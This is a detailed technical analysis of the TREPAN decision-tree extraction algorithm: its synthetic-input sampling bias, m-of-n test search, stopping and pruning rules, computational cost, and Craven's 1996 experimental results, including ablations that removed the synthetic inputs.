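If the path requires an input to fail an m-of-n test, DrawInstance makes n − m + 1 of the test's conditions false, so at most m − 1 can be true.

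Two m-of-n tests on the same path could conflict if they shared features, because a value chosen to help pass one test might make it impossible to pass the other. Finding values that satisfy many such tests at once is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. TREPAN avoids the problem by never using the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path.

Craven illustrates DrawInstance with two features. The first, x1, is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second, x2, is true half the time. The path requires x1 > 0.4 and at least one of two conditions, x1 < 0.6 and x2 = true.

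The first step restricts x1 to values between 0.4 and 1. A third of that range lies below 0.6, so the condition x1 < 0.6 has a probability of 1/3, while x2 = true has a probability of 1/2. Dividing each probability by their sum, 5/6, gives selection probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. The procedure happens to select x2 = true. This satisfies the m-of-n test, so x1 can take any value above 0.4, and the procedure draws 0.65.

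### A bias in the draws

Craven writes that this procedure draws inputs from the joint distribution of the features, given the constraints. His own example gives a different result when worked through, though the thesis does not include that calculation.

Among inputs with x1 > 0.4, both conditions hold with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that only x1 < 0.6 holds is 1/6, and the probability that only x2 = true holds is 1/3. In the remaining third of cases, neither holds and the input does not reach the node. Both conditions therefore hold for exactly 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 25% of the inputs that reach the node.

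Both conditions hold in 40% of DrawInstance's draws. In 20% of draws, it selects x1 < 0.6 (probability 2/5) and x2 is then true (probability 1/2). In another 20%, it selects x2 = true (probability 3/5) and x1 then falls below 0.6 (probability 1/3).

| Conditions that hold | Exact distribution | DrawInstance, global model | DrawInstance, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 40% | 60% |
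| Only x1 < 0.6 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Only x2 = true | 50% | 40% | 30% |

This happens because an input that satisfies both conditions can arise in two ways, once through each condition. For any test that requires at least one of n conditions, DrawInstance gives an input that meets k of them k times the weight it should have. An easy correction would be to count the conditions that a draw meets and keep the draw with probability 1/k.

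The last column of the table shows the result when TREPAN has also refitted its model at the node. All the training examples there have already passed the test, so x1 < 0.6 holds for half of them and x2 = true for three quarters. DrawInstance starts from these higher frequencies and then imposes the test again, so both conditions now hold together in 60% of the draws. A local model can thus capture some real links between features while making this bias worse.

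The bias can change a leaf's label. Suppose a test requires at least two of three independent conditions, each condition holds 60% of the time, and the network outputs "on" only when all three hold. The network outputs "on" for a third of the inputs that pass the test, so the leaf should be labeled "off". DrawInstance imposes two of the conditions and leaves the third to chance, so all three hold in 60% of its draws. If the leaf's label rests mainly on those draws, it will be "on", which matches the network's output for a third of the inputs that would reach the leaf under the model, instead of the two thirds that "off" would match.

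Longer tests can produce much larger distortions. One tree that Craven extracted for protein-coding DNA contains a test that requires at least 14 of 28 conditions. If each condition held independently half the time, inputs that pass the test would meet about 16 conditions on average. DrawInstance imposes 14 and leaves the other 14 to chance, so its draws would meet 21 on average. Inputs that meet 21 or more should make up about 1% of the sample but would make up 60%. Most of the synthetic inputs would then lie far from the borderline cases typical of the node. The real conditions are neither independent nor equally likely, so the actual distortion may have been smaller or larger.

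Rejection sampling would avoid the bias. It draws all the features without regard to the m-of-n test and discards any input that fails. In Craven's example with two features, it would keep two draws in three, and both conditions would hold in 25% of those it kept. The method is slower when few inputs pass the test. The same DNA tree has a test that requires at least 11 of 13 conditions, and if each held half the time, only about 1 draw in 89 would pass. Collecting 10,000 inputs would then take about 890,000 draws, although the network would have to classify only the ones that passed.

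An exact draw is only as realistic as the instance model behind it. If the model treats the five equal features as independent, and no test constrains any of them, rejection sampling would also produce an impossible input 15 times out of 16.

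## 1996: how TREPAN grows the tree from real and synthetic inputs

Once TREPAN can draw inputs that reach any given node, it grows a tree much as C4.5 does. Craven and Shavlik set out the loop in their article on data mining:

1. Have the network label every training example. These labels replace the true classes.
2. Create the root as a leaf. Fit an instance model, draw query instances until the root has min_sample inputs, and have the network label them. Give the root the most common class.
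3. Put the root in a queue of leaves that await expansion. Store its training examples, its query instances and the conditions for reaching it (none, for the root).
4. Take the most promising leaf from the queue and choose a test for it, using the real and synthetic inputs together.
5. Create a child for each outcome of the test. Pass down the training examples with that outcome, draw new query instances that would reach the child until it has min_sample inputs, and label it with their most common class.
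6. Put the child in the queue, unless the network almost certainly gives the same class to everything that reaches it.
7. Return to step 4 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

In step 5, TREPAN discards the parent's query instances. The parent's test was chosen because it best separated those inputs, so reusing them would make the children look purer than they are. Discarding them also means many calls to the network. Craven allowed up to 31 tests per tree, each with two outcomes, so a full tree has 63 nodes. With min_sample at 10,000, a full tree for a small dataset such as the heart records requires nearly 630,000 classifications.

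Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) leave this step out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. Their algorithm, TREPAC, draws one set of inputs at the start, has the oracle label them and grows the whole tree from them, so fewer inputs reach each node as the tree gets deeper, as in C4.5.

### How much of the evidence is synthetic

Each input counts equally in the choice of a test, whether it is real or synthetic. The balance between the two depends on the size of the dataset and the depth of the node:

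| Node | Real examples | Synthetic share, min_sample 1,000 | Synthetic share, min_sample 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA, root | 15,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Protein-coding DNA, depth 1 | 7,500 | 0% | 25% |
| Heart disease, root | 273 | 72.7% | 97.3% |
| Heart disease, depth 2 | 68 | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| Heart disease, depth 5 | 9 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The figures for nodes below the roots assume that every test splits the examples evenly. At the last of these nodes, the nine real patients can change a class's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

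The real patients keep one important role. For a continuous feature, TREPAN has to decide which thresholds to try, and Craven takes these from the training examples at the node. TREPAN sorts their values and considers the midpoint between two neighbours only if the network puts them in different classes. Suppose the nine patients have these ages and network classes:

| Age | 41 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 63 | 68 |
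|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | healthy | healthy | healthy | disease | disease | healthy | disease | disease | disease |

Only three of the eight midpoints qualify: 50, 56 and 58.5. The 9,991 synthetic patients help TREPAN choose the best of the three, but they cannot add a fourth. If the network's answer tends to change at 51.5, the nearest available test is at 50, which puts everyone between 50 and 51.5 on the wrong side.

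Craven justifies the restriction to class changes with a proof by Fayyad and Irani (1992) that information gain is always highest at such a point. The proof assumes that the thresholds and the gain come from the same examples. Here the thresholds come from nine patients and the gain from 10,000, so the best threshold may be missing from the list. If the network gives all nine patients the same class, the rule yields no thresholds. TREPAN could then test only discrete features at this node, even if a third of the synthetic patients belonged to the other class. Craven's pseudo-code is less strict than his description and passes all the inputs at the node to the step that lists candidate tests, so anyone reimplementing TREPAN has to choose between the two versions.

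### Which leaf to expand next

The order of expansion makes little difference to C4.5, which keeps splitting until every branch meets a stopping rule. It matters for TREPAN because the size limit may end the process early. TREPAN therefore scores each leaf N by

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

and expands the leaf with the highest score. Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the estimated share of those on which the leaf's label matches the network's answer. Suppose leaf A receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them, while leaf B receives 10% and agrees on 70%. A scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and B scores 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands B, although four times as many inputs reach A.

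The score is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get the wrong label there. As Ozaki and colleagues point out, a tree's error is the sum of the errors of its leaves, so the scores of all the leaves add up to one minus the tree's fidelity. Perfecting B would raise the tree's fidelity by three percentage points, compared with two for A.

A high score does not guarantee that any single test will help. Ozaki and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kearns and Mansour that avoids this problem by trying every test at every leaf and adding the one that reduces the tree's error most. Ozaki and colleagues consider it useful only in theory, because the true error is unknown and the search takes a lot of computation.

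Later descriptions of TREPAN sometimes change the score. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, describe a queue ordered by entropy, which is the quantity info(S) from the formula for information gain. Entropy measures how mixed the classes are at a leaf and ignores how many inputs arrive there. A third leaf, C, shows the difference:

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | f(N) | Entropy (bits) |
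|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95% | 0.020 | 0.29 |
| B | 10% | 70% | 0.030 | 0.88 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.005 | 1.00 |

Ordered by entropy, C comes first, although perfecting it would raise the tree's fidelity by only half a point.

TREPAN estimates both parts of f(N) from the mixture of real and synthetic inputs. To estimate reach, it records the share of inputs that took each branch at each test and multiplies these shares along the path to N. A poor instance model can therefore make TREPAN grow the tree in the wrong places as well as choose the wrong tests.

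The five hospital features that are always equal make this concrete. Suppose again that the network outputs "on" when at least three of them are "yes", that TREPAN draws from a global model, and, for simplicity, that it uses only single-feature tests. It has tested x1 at the root and x2 on both sides. If the few real examples near the root are ignored, the four leaves score as follows:

| Leaf | Estimated reach | Estimated fidelity | f(N) | Real patients who reach it |
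|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 yes, x2 yes | 25% | 87.5% | 0.031 | 50% |
| x1 yes, x2 no | 25% | 50% | 0.125 | none |
| x1 no, x2 yes | 25% | 50% | 0.125 | none |
| x1 no, x2 no | 25% | 87.5% | 0.031 | 50% |

The tree has matched the network perfectly for real patients since the test of x1. But TREPAN will next expand the two leaves that no patient can reach, because their scores are four times as high. The lack of training examples at these leaves might serve as a warning, but the published loop has no rule against expanding such a leaf and draws all 10,000 inputs from the model.

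### Tests with several conditions

There are far too many possible m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN builds them up step by step. It begins with a seed, the single-condition test with the highest information gain, and then changes it with two operators:

- Add a condition and keep m the same. "At least 2 of x1, x2" becomes "at least 2 of x1, x2, x3", which is easier to pass.
- Add a condition and raise m by one. "At least 2 of x1, x2" becomes "at least 3 of x1, x2, x3", which is harder to pass.

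The search continues until no change improves the gain. Suppose that x1 to x5 are independent, as they are in draws from a global model, and that the network again outputs "on" when at least three of them are "yes". One route through the search is:

| Test | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| x1 | 0.104 |
| at least 2 of x1, x2 | 0.148 |
| at least 2 of x1, x2, x3 | 0.304 |
| at least 3 of x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.419 |
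| at least 3 of x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 1.000 |

One m-of-n test thus reproduces the network exactly, while a tree of single-feature tests would need many nodes. But if the five features are always equal in real patients, x1 alone would gain the full 1.000 bit on their data, and the search would stop at the seed. The longer test is just as faithful on real patients, but a reader may conclude from it that the network uses five separate facts.

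In their conference paper, Craven and Shavlik judged tests by gain ratio and kept only the best one at each step. Craven later switched to information gain and a beam search of width two, which keeps the two best tests and tries to extend both. *X-TREPAN* (2015), an extension of TREPAN, lets the user set the beam width.

Craven's argument for the wider beam contains a mistake. His example is a network that outputs "on" when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are false. The seeds "x1 is true" and "x1 is false" have equal gains because they divide the inputs identically, and he writes that a search starting from the wrong one would miss the ideal test. But a search starting from "x1 is true" can reach "at least 2 of x1, x2, x3 are true", which divides the inputs the same way as the ideal test with the branches swapped, and the tree can swap its leaf labels to match. Every m-of-n test has an equivalent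 with the branches swapped. A wider beam can still help when the second-best test at one step leads to the best one later.

With many candidate conditions, some will raise the gain slightly by chance. TREPAN therefore accepts a change only if a χ² test at the 5% level finds that the new test divides the inputs significantly differently from the old one. The more inputs there are, the smaller the proportion that must change branches. If the comparison works like the χ² test that TREPAN applies to instance models, and half the inputs pass the old test, that proportion is about half for nine inputs, 5.5% for 1,000 and 1.7% for 10,000. Synthetic inputs therefore allow TREPAN to add conditions that the real examples at a node are too few to justify. Those conditions reflect real differences in how the network treats the synthetic inputs, but they may concern combinations that hardly occur in practice.

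TREPAN also simplifies its tests. If a test contains both "x3" and "not x3", exactly one of them always holds, so TREPAN removes both and lowers m by one. When the search ends, it checks each condition and drops any whose removal does not reduce the gain. This doesn't shorten the five-condition test above, since every condition matters for the synthetic inputs.

TREPAN can't use a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path. This restriction keeps drawing inputs tractable, and Craven adds that it saves readers from having to work out how overlapping tests interact. But a test with 28 conditions, like the one in Craven's DNA tree, may rule out up to 28 of the 64 features for every m-of-n test below it.

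### When a node becomes a leaf for good

There is no point in splitting a node if the network gives every input there the same class. TREPAN cannot check every input, so it asks how many must agree before it can be confident that exceptions are rare. Suppose that a share p̂ of n inputs belongs to the most common class. At significance level α, the lower confidence limit for the true share is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

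where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, 1.645 for α = 5% and 2.326 for α = 1%. If all the inputs agree, p̂ is 1 and the square root shrinks to z/2n. The two terms with z² in the numerator then cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}$$

TREPAN requires this limit to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the largest share of exceptions it will tolerate. Solving for n gives the number of unanimous inputs it needs:

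$$m_L = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 52 inputs at the 5% level, which Craven and Shavlik used in their conference paper, and about 103 at the 1% level, which Craven used later. The formula is an approximation. If exactly 5% of inputs were exceptions, 52 draws would miss them all 6.9% of the time, and 103 draws would do so 0.5% of the time.

In practice, the formula matters less than min_sample. A node with 10,000 inputs has far more than the formula's 103, so TREPAN closes it only if all 10,000 have the same class. A single synthetic patient with a different class keeps the node open, even if that patient could not exist. This usually does little harm by itself, because a node with one exception in 10,000 has a very low f(N) and may never reach the front of the queue.

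*X-TREPAN* describes a simpler rule, which stops growth when all the training examples at a node share a class. Impossible patients don't influence that decision, but deep in the tree it relies on very few real ones. If nine examples at a node all share a class, the formula above shows at the 5% level only that the true share of that class is at least 77%.

### The size of the final tree

The user sets the maximum number of tests. Craven and Shavlik set it at 15, and Craven later set it at 31. Because TREPAN adds one test at a time, it produces a series of trees, each extending the one before. It can then measure each tree's fidelity on a validation set and return the one that scores highest.

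Validation is the only step that relies on real inputs alone. If synthetic inputs have led TREPAN to choose poor tests later in the tree, fidelity on the validation set should fall, and TREPAN can go back to a smaller tree. This check is weakest for small datasets, where TREPAN depends most on synthetic inputs. Craven set aside a tenth of the training examples, which in the heart data is about 27 patients and leaves 246 for growing the tree. If the true fidelity is 95%, a measurement on 27 patients has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points on the 1,500 examples set aside in the DNA data.

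C4.5, by contrast, grows an oversized tree before it prunes, because a test with no information gain of its own may make a later test useful. For example, if a network outputs "on" when exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, testing either feature alone gains nothing, but testing both gives the answer. Craven preferred to stop early because his users want small trees and he didn't see the problem in his experiments. He suggests that m-of-n tests are less prone to it. In this example they are, since the test "at least 2 of x1, x2" immediately gains 0.311 bits.

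TREPAN does little pruning of its own. If every leaf below a node has the same label, it replaces the subtree with one leaf, which leaves the tree's predictions unchanged. Such subtrees arise because TREPAN picks tests by information gain, and a test can gain information without improving fidelity. Suppose the network outputs "on" for 80% of the inputs at a node, and a test splits them into two equal groups, one with 99% "on" and the other with 61%. The test gains information, but both children get the label "on", so the tree is no more faithful to the network.

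### What it costs

Let m be the number of inputs at a node, n the number of features and v the largest number of values that a discrete feature can take. An m-of-n test can have up to nv conditions, so evaluating one on all the inputs takes on the order of mnv operations. Each step of the search considers up to mn changes, since each of the n features may offer up to m thresholds, and there can be up to nv steps. Multiplying the three gives the worst-case cost of expanding a node:

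$$O(mnv \times mn \times nv) = O(m^2n^3v^2)$$

Drawing the inputs takes less computation than searching for a test, as long as the node's depth, d, is no greater than the number of features. Without m-of-n tests, the search takes so much less computation that drawing the inputs accounts for most of the total, which falls to O(dm²n).

By the first formula, doubling the number of features multiplies the worst-case running time by eight, and raising min_sample from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by 100. The factor of 100 is probably too high. If thresholds come only from the real examples, extra synthetic inputs make each test slower to evaluate but add no thresholds, so the search takes about ten times as long.

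These formulas also assume that the network classifies each input in a fixed, short time. That was reasonable for the small networks of 1996, but querying a large model can take much longer than the search. When Ozaki and colleagues extracted trees from BERT-based language models on a laptop, labelling samples of 124 to 546 sentences took between about 85 and 510 seconds, while growing the trees took negligible time. If the smallest sample took the shortest time and the largest took the longest, each label took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. At that speed, the 630,000 queries for a full TREPAN tree would take five to seven days, although faster hardware and batching would shorten this considerably.

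## 1996: what TREPAN's own experiments showed

Craven and Shavlik first tested TREPAN in their conference paper, on four classification tasks with min_sample at 1,000. In his thesis, Craven repeated those tasks with min_sample at 10,000, added four more, and then removed or replaced parts of the algorithm one at a time. One of these experiments removed the synthetic inputs, and it is the most direct test of whether they help.

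### Four tasks with min_sample at 1,000

The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising protein-coding DNA, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), and telling Democrats from Republicans in the US House of Representatives by their votes. Craven explains that he chose tasks on which networks predict better than ordinary decision trees, because only then is there a reason to extract a tree from the network. The results therefore don't show how often networks have this advantage.

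Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, an algorithm by Murphy and Pazzani that grows trees with m-of-n tests directly from the training data. All the scores below are averages on held-out data:

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
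| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on every task, and the differences were statistically significant on every task except promoters. ID2-of-3 also uses m-of-n tests, so those tests alone cannot explain TREPAN's higher accuracy. Learning from the network must have helped, but this comparison does not separate the benefit of the network's labels from the benefit of the synthetic inputs.

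TREPAN's trees were also small, with 9 to 12 tests on average, while C4.5's had between 11 and 155. Because an m-of-n test can be long, Craven and Shavlik also counted the conditions in each tree's tests. TREPAN's trees for protein-coding DNA had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155, but for promoters TREPAN's had 23.8 and C4.5's only 11.2. ID2-of-3 produced the longest trees on every task. These counts are a proxy for readability, which nobody tested on readers.

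### The same tasks with min_sample at 10,000

Fidelity was higher on all four tasks in the thesis:

| Task | Fidelity, conference paper | Fidelity, thesis | Tests per tree, paper and thesis | Conditions per tree, paper and thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 11.8, 10.7 | 20.8, 24.4 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 11.2, 11.5 | 20.8, 29.7 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 9.2, 11.7 | 23.8, 105.5 |
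| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 10.0, 9.0 | 36.0, 70.5 |

The networks' accuracies are identical in the two rounds, so Craven probably used the same networks and changed only the extraction. Besides raising min_sample, he doubled the maximum size of the tree, replaced gain ratio with information gain, widened the search for m-of-n tests, refitted the instance model at some nodes and made the stopping rule stricter. Any of these changes could have raised fidelity, so the larger samples may not explain the increase.

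The trees kept roughly the same number of tests, but the tests became longer, especially for promoters, which hints at what happened. Larger samples can lengthen tests because they let TREPAN justify conditions that make only a small difference. A wider search can also lengthen them. When Craven narrowed the beam from two tests to one in his improved version of ID2-of-3, the trees had fewer conditions on all four tasks, and the number for protein-coding DNA fell from 344 to 283.

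The gains on the three small datasets also amount to few examples, with about 6 of the 303 patients for heart disease, 4 of the 435 representatives for voting and 16 of the 468 sequences for promoters.

*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a later implementation of TREPAN that needed only 30 inputs to choose a test and averaged about 92% fidelity on held-out data. High fidelity therefore doesn't always require the 10,000 inputs used in 1996. The datasets and models were different, however, so the 1996 experiments may still have needed that many.

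### All six classification tasks

The thesis adds two larger classification tasks. In one, called NETtalk, a network reads a window of seven letters from an English word and predicts the stress of the middle letter, choosing among five classes. In the other, a committee of twenty networks diagnoses faults in local telephone lines, choosing among three. Craven also replaced ID2-of-3 with his improved version, ID2-of-3+:

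| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
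| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |

TREPAN was significantly more accurate than both C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ on heart disease, telephone faults and protein-coding DNA. On voting and promoters, its lead could be due to chance. On NETtalk, it beat C4.5 but lost to ID2-of-3+, and both differences were significant. Craven blames this loss largely on TREPAN's limit of 31 tests per tree, which was too low for NETtalk. The ID2-of-3+ trees had no such limit and contained 137 tests on average.

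The full comparison of sizes is mixed:

| Task | C4.5: tests | ID2-of-3+: tests, conditions | TREPAN: tests, conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0, 37.2 | 10.7, 24.4 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1, 14.5 | 11.5, 29.7 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2, 41.3 | 11.7, 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0, 475.5 | 9.5, 26.3 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 | 137.0, 258.0 | 26.2, 68.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 | 63.3, 344.3 | 9.0, 70.5 |

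Each C4.5 test has one condition, so its counts of tests and conditions are the same. One of Craven's tables lists 109.9 conditions for ID2-of-3+'s telephone trees, which is impossible because those trees have 215 tests and every test has at least one condition. The 475.5 given here comes from a later table in the thesis.

Craven concludes that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as ordinary ones. That is fair for most of the tasks but hard to accept for promoters, where TREPAN's trees have fifteen times as many conditions as C4.5's. He notes that the promoter networks give significant weight to many of the 57 features, so a small tree may be unable to copy them well.

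### Did the trees copy the networks' mistakes?

An accurate tree will agree with an accurate network much of the time even if it has learned nothing from the network, because both are often right. Agreement on inputs that the network gets wrong is a harder test of imitation. Craven does not report fidelity on these inputs separately, but for two-class tasks it can be calculated from his averages.

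With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Write A_N for the network's accuracy, A_T for the tree's and F for fidelity. The sum A_N + A_T counts every input that both get right twice and every disagreement once. The share that both get right is therefore (A_N + A_T + F − 1)/2, and the remaining agreements are shared mistakes:

$$\text{both wrong} = F - \frac{A_N + A_T + F - 1}{2} = \frac{1 + F - A_N - A_T}{2}$$

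For protein-coding DNA this gives (1 + 0.941 − 0.941 − 0.931)/2, or about 3.5% of the sequences. The network is wrong on 5.9%, so the tree repeats 58% of its mistakes. The same calculation for the other two-class tasks gives:

| Task | Fidelity overall | Fidelity where the network is right | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 96.0% | 97% | 91% |
| Voting | 96.8% | 98% | 85% |
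| Promoters | 89.1% | 92% | 59% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 96% | 58% |

The heart-disease trees closely match their networks' predictions even where the networks are wrong. On the two DNA tasks, the trees correctly classify about four in ten of the sequences that the networks misclassify. Someone who reads one of the DNA trees to learn why the network makes mistakes could easily be misled, even though overall fidelity looks high.

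Craven also did not measure fidelity, or how often the trees agreed with the networks, for C4.5. Two models must disagree on at least as large a share of inputs as the difference between their accuracies. For heart disease, this difference is 9.9 points, so C4.5's fidelity was at most 90.1%, well below TREPAN's 96.0%. On each of the other five tasks, C4.5's maximum possible fidelity is higher than TREPAN's score. For protein-coding DNA, the maximum is 96.3% and TREPAN scored 94.1%. C4.5 probably fell well short of these maximums, but heart disease is the only task for which the published figures prove that TREPAN's trees were more faithful.

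### Removing the synthetic inputs

Craven's removal experiments provide a better baseline. He ran TREPAN on the six classification tasks in four versions:

- the normal version, which draws inputs from the marginal distributions and refits them at some nodes
- a version that fits the marginal distributions only once, to all the training data
- a version that draws inputs uniformly
- a version that draws no inputs and uses only the training examples, labelled by the network

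He grew each tree to 31 tests where possible and measured its fidelity on held-out data after every new test. The outcome for each task is a curve of fidelity against tree size, averaged over the rounds of cross-validation. Craven describes the differences from normal TREPAN as follows, with the tasks in order of the number of training examples:

| Task | Training examples (approx.) | No synthetic inputs | Uniform sampling |
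|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 273 | clearly worse | considerably worse |
| Voting | 392 | little difference | no marked difference |
| Promoters | 421 | clearly worse | no marked difference |
| Telephone faults | 2,417 | considerably better | dramatically worse |
| NETtalk | 4,894 | clearly worse | considerably worse |
| Protein-coding DNA | 15,000 | little difference | no marked difference |

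Synthetic inputs thus helped on three tasks, made little difference on two and did harm on one.

On heart disease and promoters, the trees grown without synthetic inputs often became less faithful as they grew, as one would expect when tests are chosen using only a few examples. Their curves also stop early because small trees already separated all the training examples by class. On NETtalk, fidelity without synthetic inputs did not decline as the trees grew, but it was lower than with synthetic inputs at every size.

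For protein-coding DNA, Craven points to the large training set, which leaves TREPAN little need for synthetic inputs near the top of the tree. Synthetic inputs are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 1.7-point rise in fidelity on this task between the conference paper and the thesis.

Dataset size does not fully explain these results, though. Voting had slightly fewer training examples than promoters but lost almost nothing without synthetic inputs. The voting networks may have been easier to copy. NETtalk had nearly 4,900 examples and still benefited from synthetic inputs, perhaps because each of its seven positions can hold any of 26 letters or a blank, which spreads the examples thinly over many combinations.

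Realistic synthetic inputs worked better than uniformly sampled ones on some tasks. Under uniform sampling, "q" appears in a NETtalk window as often as "e", and the tree has to devote tests to strings of letters that rarely occur in English. On the promoter task, synthetic inputs clearly helped, but the choice of distribution made no marked difference. The four DNA bases are probably about equally common at most positions, which would make the marginal distributions close to uniform.

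Refitting the marginal distributions had almost no effect on any task. Craven suggests that either the local models were no closer to the real distribution than the global one, or a closer model does not help to extract a better tree. The second explanation is hard to accept as a general rule, because the source of the inputs changed fidelity a great deal on the telephone task. The first seems more likely, given how rarely TREPAN refits its model deep in the tree.

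These experiments have several weaknesses. Craven ran no significance tests on the curves and gives no measure of their spread, so phrases such as "clearly worse" rest on his reading of the averages. He also let every tree grow without using a validation set to choose its size. In normal use, TREPAN could have returned one of the smaller and more faithful heart-disease trees, so the gap between the largest trees exaggerates what a user would lose by going without synthetic inputs. Removing the synthetic inputs also affects the choice of tests, the labels of the leaves and the order of expansion together, so the experiment cannot show which of these benefited from them.

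Craven removed two other parts of TREPAN in the same way. Replacing m-of-n tests with single-feature tests made trees of the same size less faithful on most tasks. On the promoter task, a tree with one m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Expanding the tree one level at a time gave nearly the same fidelity as expanding the most promising leaf first, so TREPAN's scores for ranking leaves, which depend partly on synthetic inputs, contributed little to fidelity on these tasks.

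### The telephone task

On the telephone task, TREPAN's fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when it used no synthetic inputs. Out of 2,686 examples, the number on which the tree and the network disagreed fell from about 287 to fewer than 135. This was the largest effect unfavourable to TREPAN among the changes Craven tried.

He attributes the result to the many known dependencies among the 23 telephone features. TREPAN's instance model misses most of these, so many of its synthetic telephone lines probably had combinations of feature values that don't occur in real ones.

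The ranking of the versions fits this explanation. Uniform sampling, which ignores both the dependencies and the frequencies of individual values, did worst. Marginal distributions, which get the frequencies right, did better, and real examples alone did best. But Craven did not test the explanation directly, which would have required a version of TREPAN that drew inputs with the dependencies intact. He left this to future work and suggested using a Bayesian network, a model that represents which features depend on which others. The telephone data were proprietary, so the thesis does not include a tree for the telephone problem, and readers cannot check whether the tree's tests concern impossible combinations.

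Dependencies between features may not be enough on their own to cause harm. Members of the same party tend to vote alike, so the features in the voting data must be strongly dependent too. TREPAN's synthetic voting records would often mix the typical votes of both parties, yet they did not noticeably lower fidelity. The harm presumably also depends on how the network classifies the unrealistic inputs. If a few tests reproduce the network's classifications of both real and unrealistic inputs, training the tree on both does little harm.

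TREPAN's validation set offers little protection here, because all the trees it compares are grown with the same synthetic inputs. A simple precaution would be to grow a second tree without synthetic inputs and return whichever scores higher on the validation set. A validation set made from a tenth of the telephone training data would have about 242 examples. At the fidelities Craven reports, the normal tree would disagree with the committee on about 26 of them and the tree without synthetic inputs on about 12 or fewer. That difference would usually be enough to pick the better tree.

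In their later article on data mining, Craven and Shavlik list the telephone task among TREPAN's applications and report that its trees were more accurate than C4.5's. They give no fidelity figures there and leave out the finding that the trees were more faithful without synthetic inputs.

### A lift controller under changed traffic

All the results so far come from held-out data, but Craven also ran an early test on shifted data, using a network that controls lifts. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. As a car approaches a floor, the network estimates the long-run value of stopping and continuing, and picks the action with the higher value. During training, passengers travelled down to the lobby, as in the late-afternoon rush.

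The 16,623 situations that Craven recorded for TREPAN all come from this downward traffic. The resulting tree has only four tests with 14 conditions in total. He then measured its fidelity on fresh runs under three kinds of traffic. The table adds the number of passengers travelling up and the average waiting times that Crites and Barto report for their networks:

| Traffic | Passengers going up from the lobby, per minute | Average wait | Fidelity |
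|---|---|---|---|
| Down only | 0 | 15 seconds | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 2 | 17 seconds | 90.8% |
| Down and twice as much up | 4 | 19 seconds | 91.9% |

Fidelity rose slightly when the traffic changed. Craven describes it as fairly consistent and does not explain the rise. The new traffic may have produced more situations in which the tree can easily match the network. For instance, the tree's first test leads to "continue" whenever a car is on its way up to any floor from the second to the seventh, and passengers going up may make that situation more common.

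The shift also had only a mild effect on the network's inputs. According to Crites and Barto, those inputs include the buttons people press to go down, but not the ones they press to go up. The simulator forces cars moving up to stop for anyone who wants to go up. The extra passengers therefore affect the inputs only indirectly, by changing where the cars are and how long people have waited to go down.

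The test also provides little evidence about synthetic inputs, because Craven did not grow a lift tree without them to compare with the three scores. After he set aside a tenth of the data for validation, about 14,960 real situations remained. This was more than min_sample, so TREPAN chose the tree's first split using only real inputs. It used synthetic inputs only further down the tree, which was very small.

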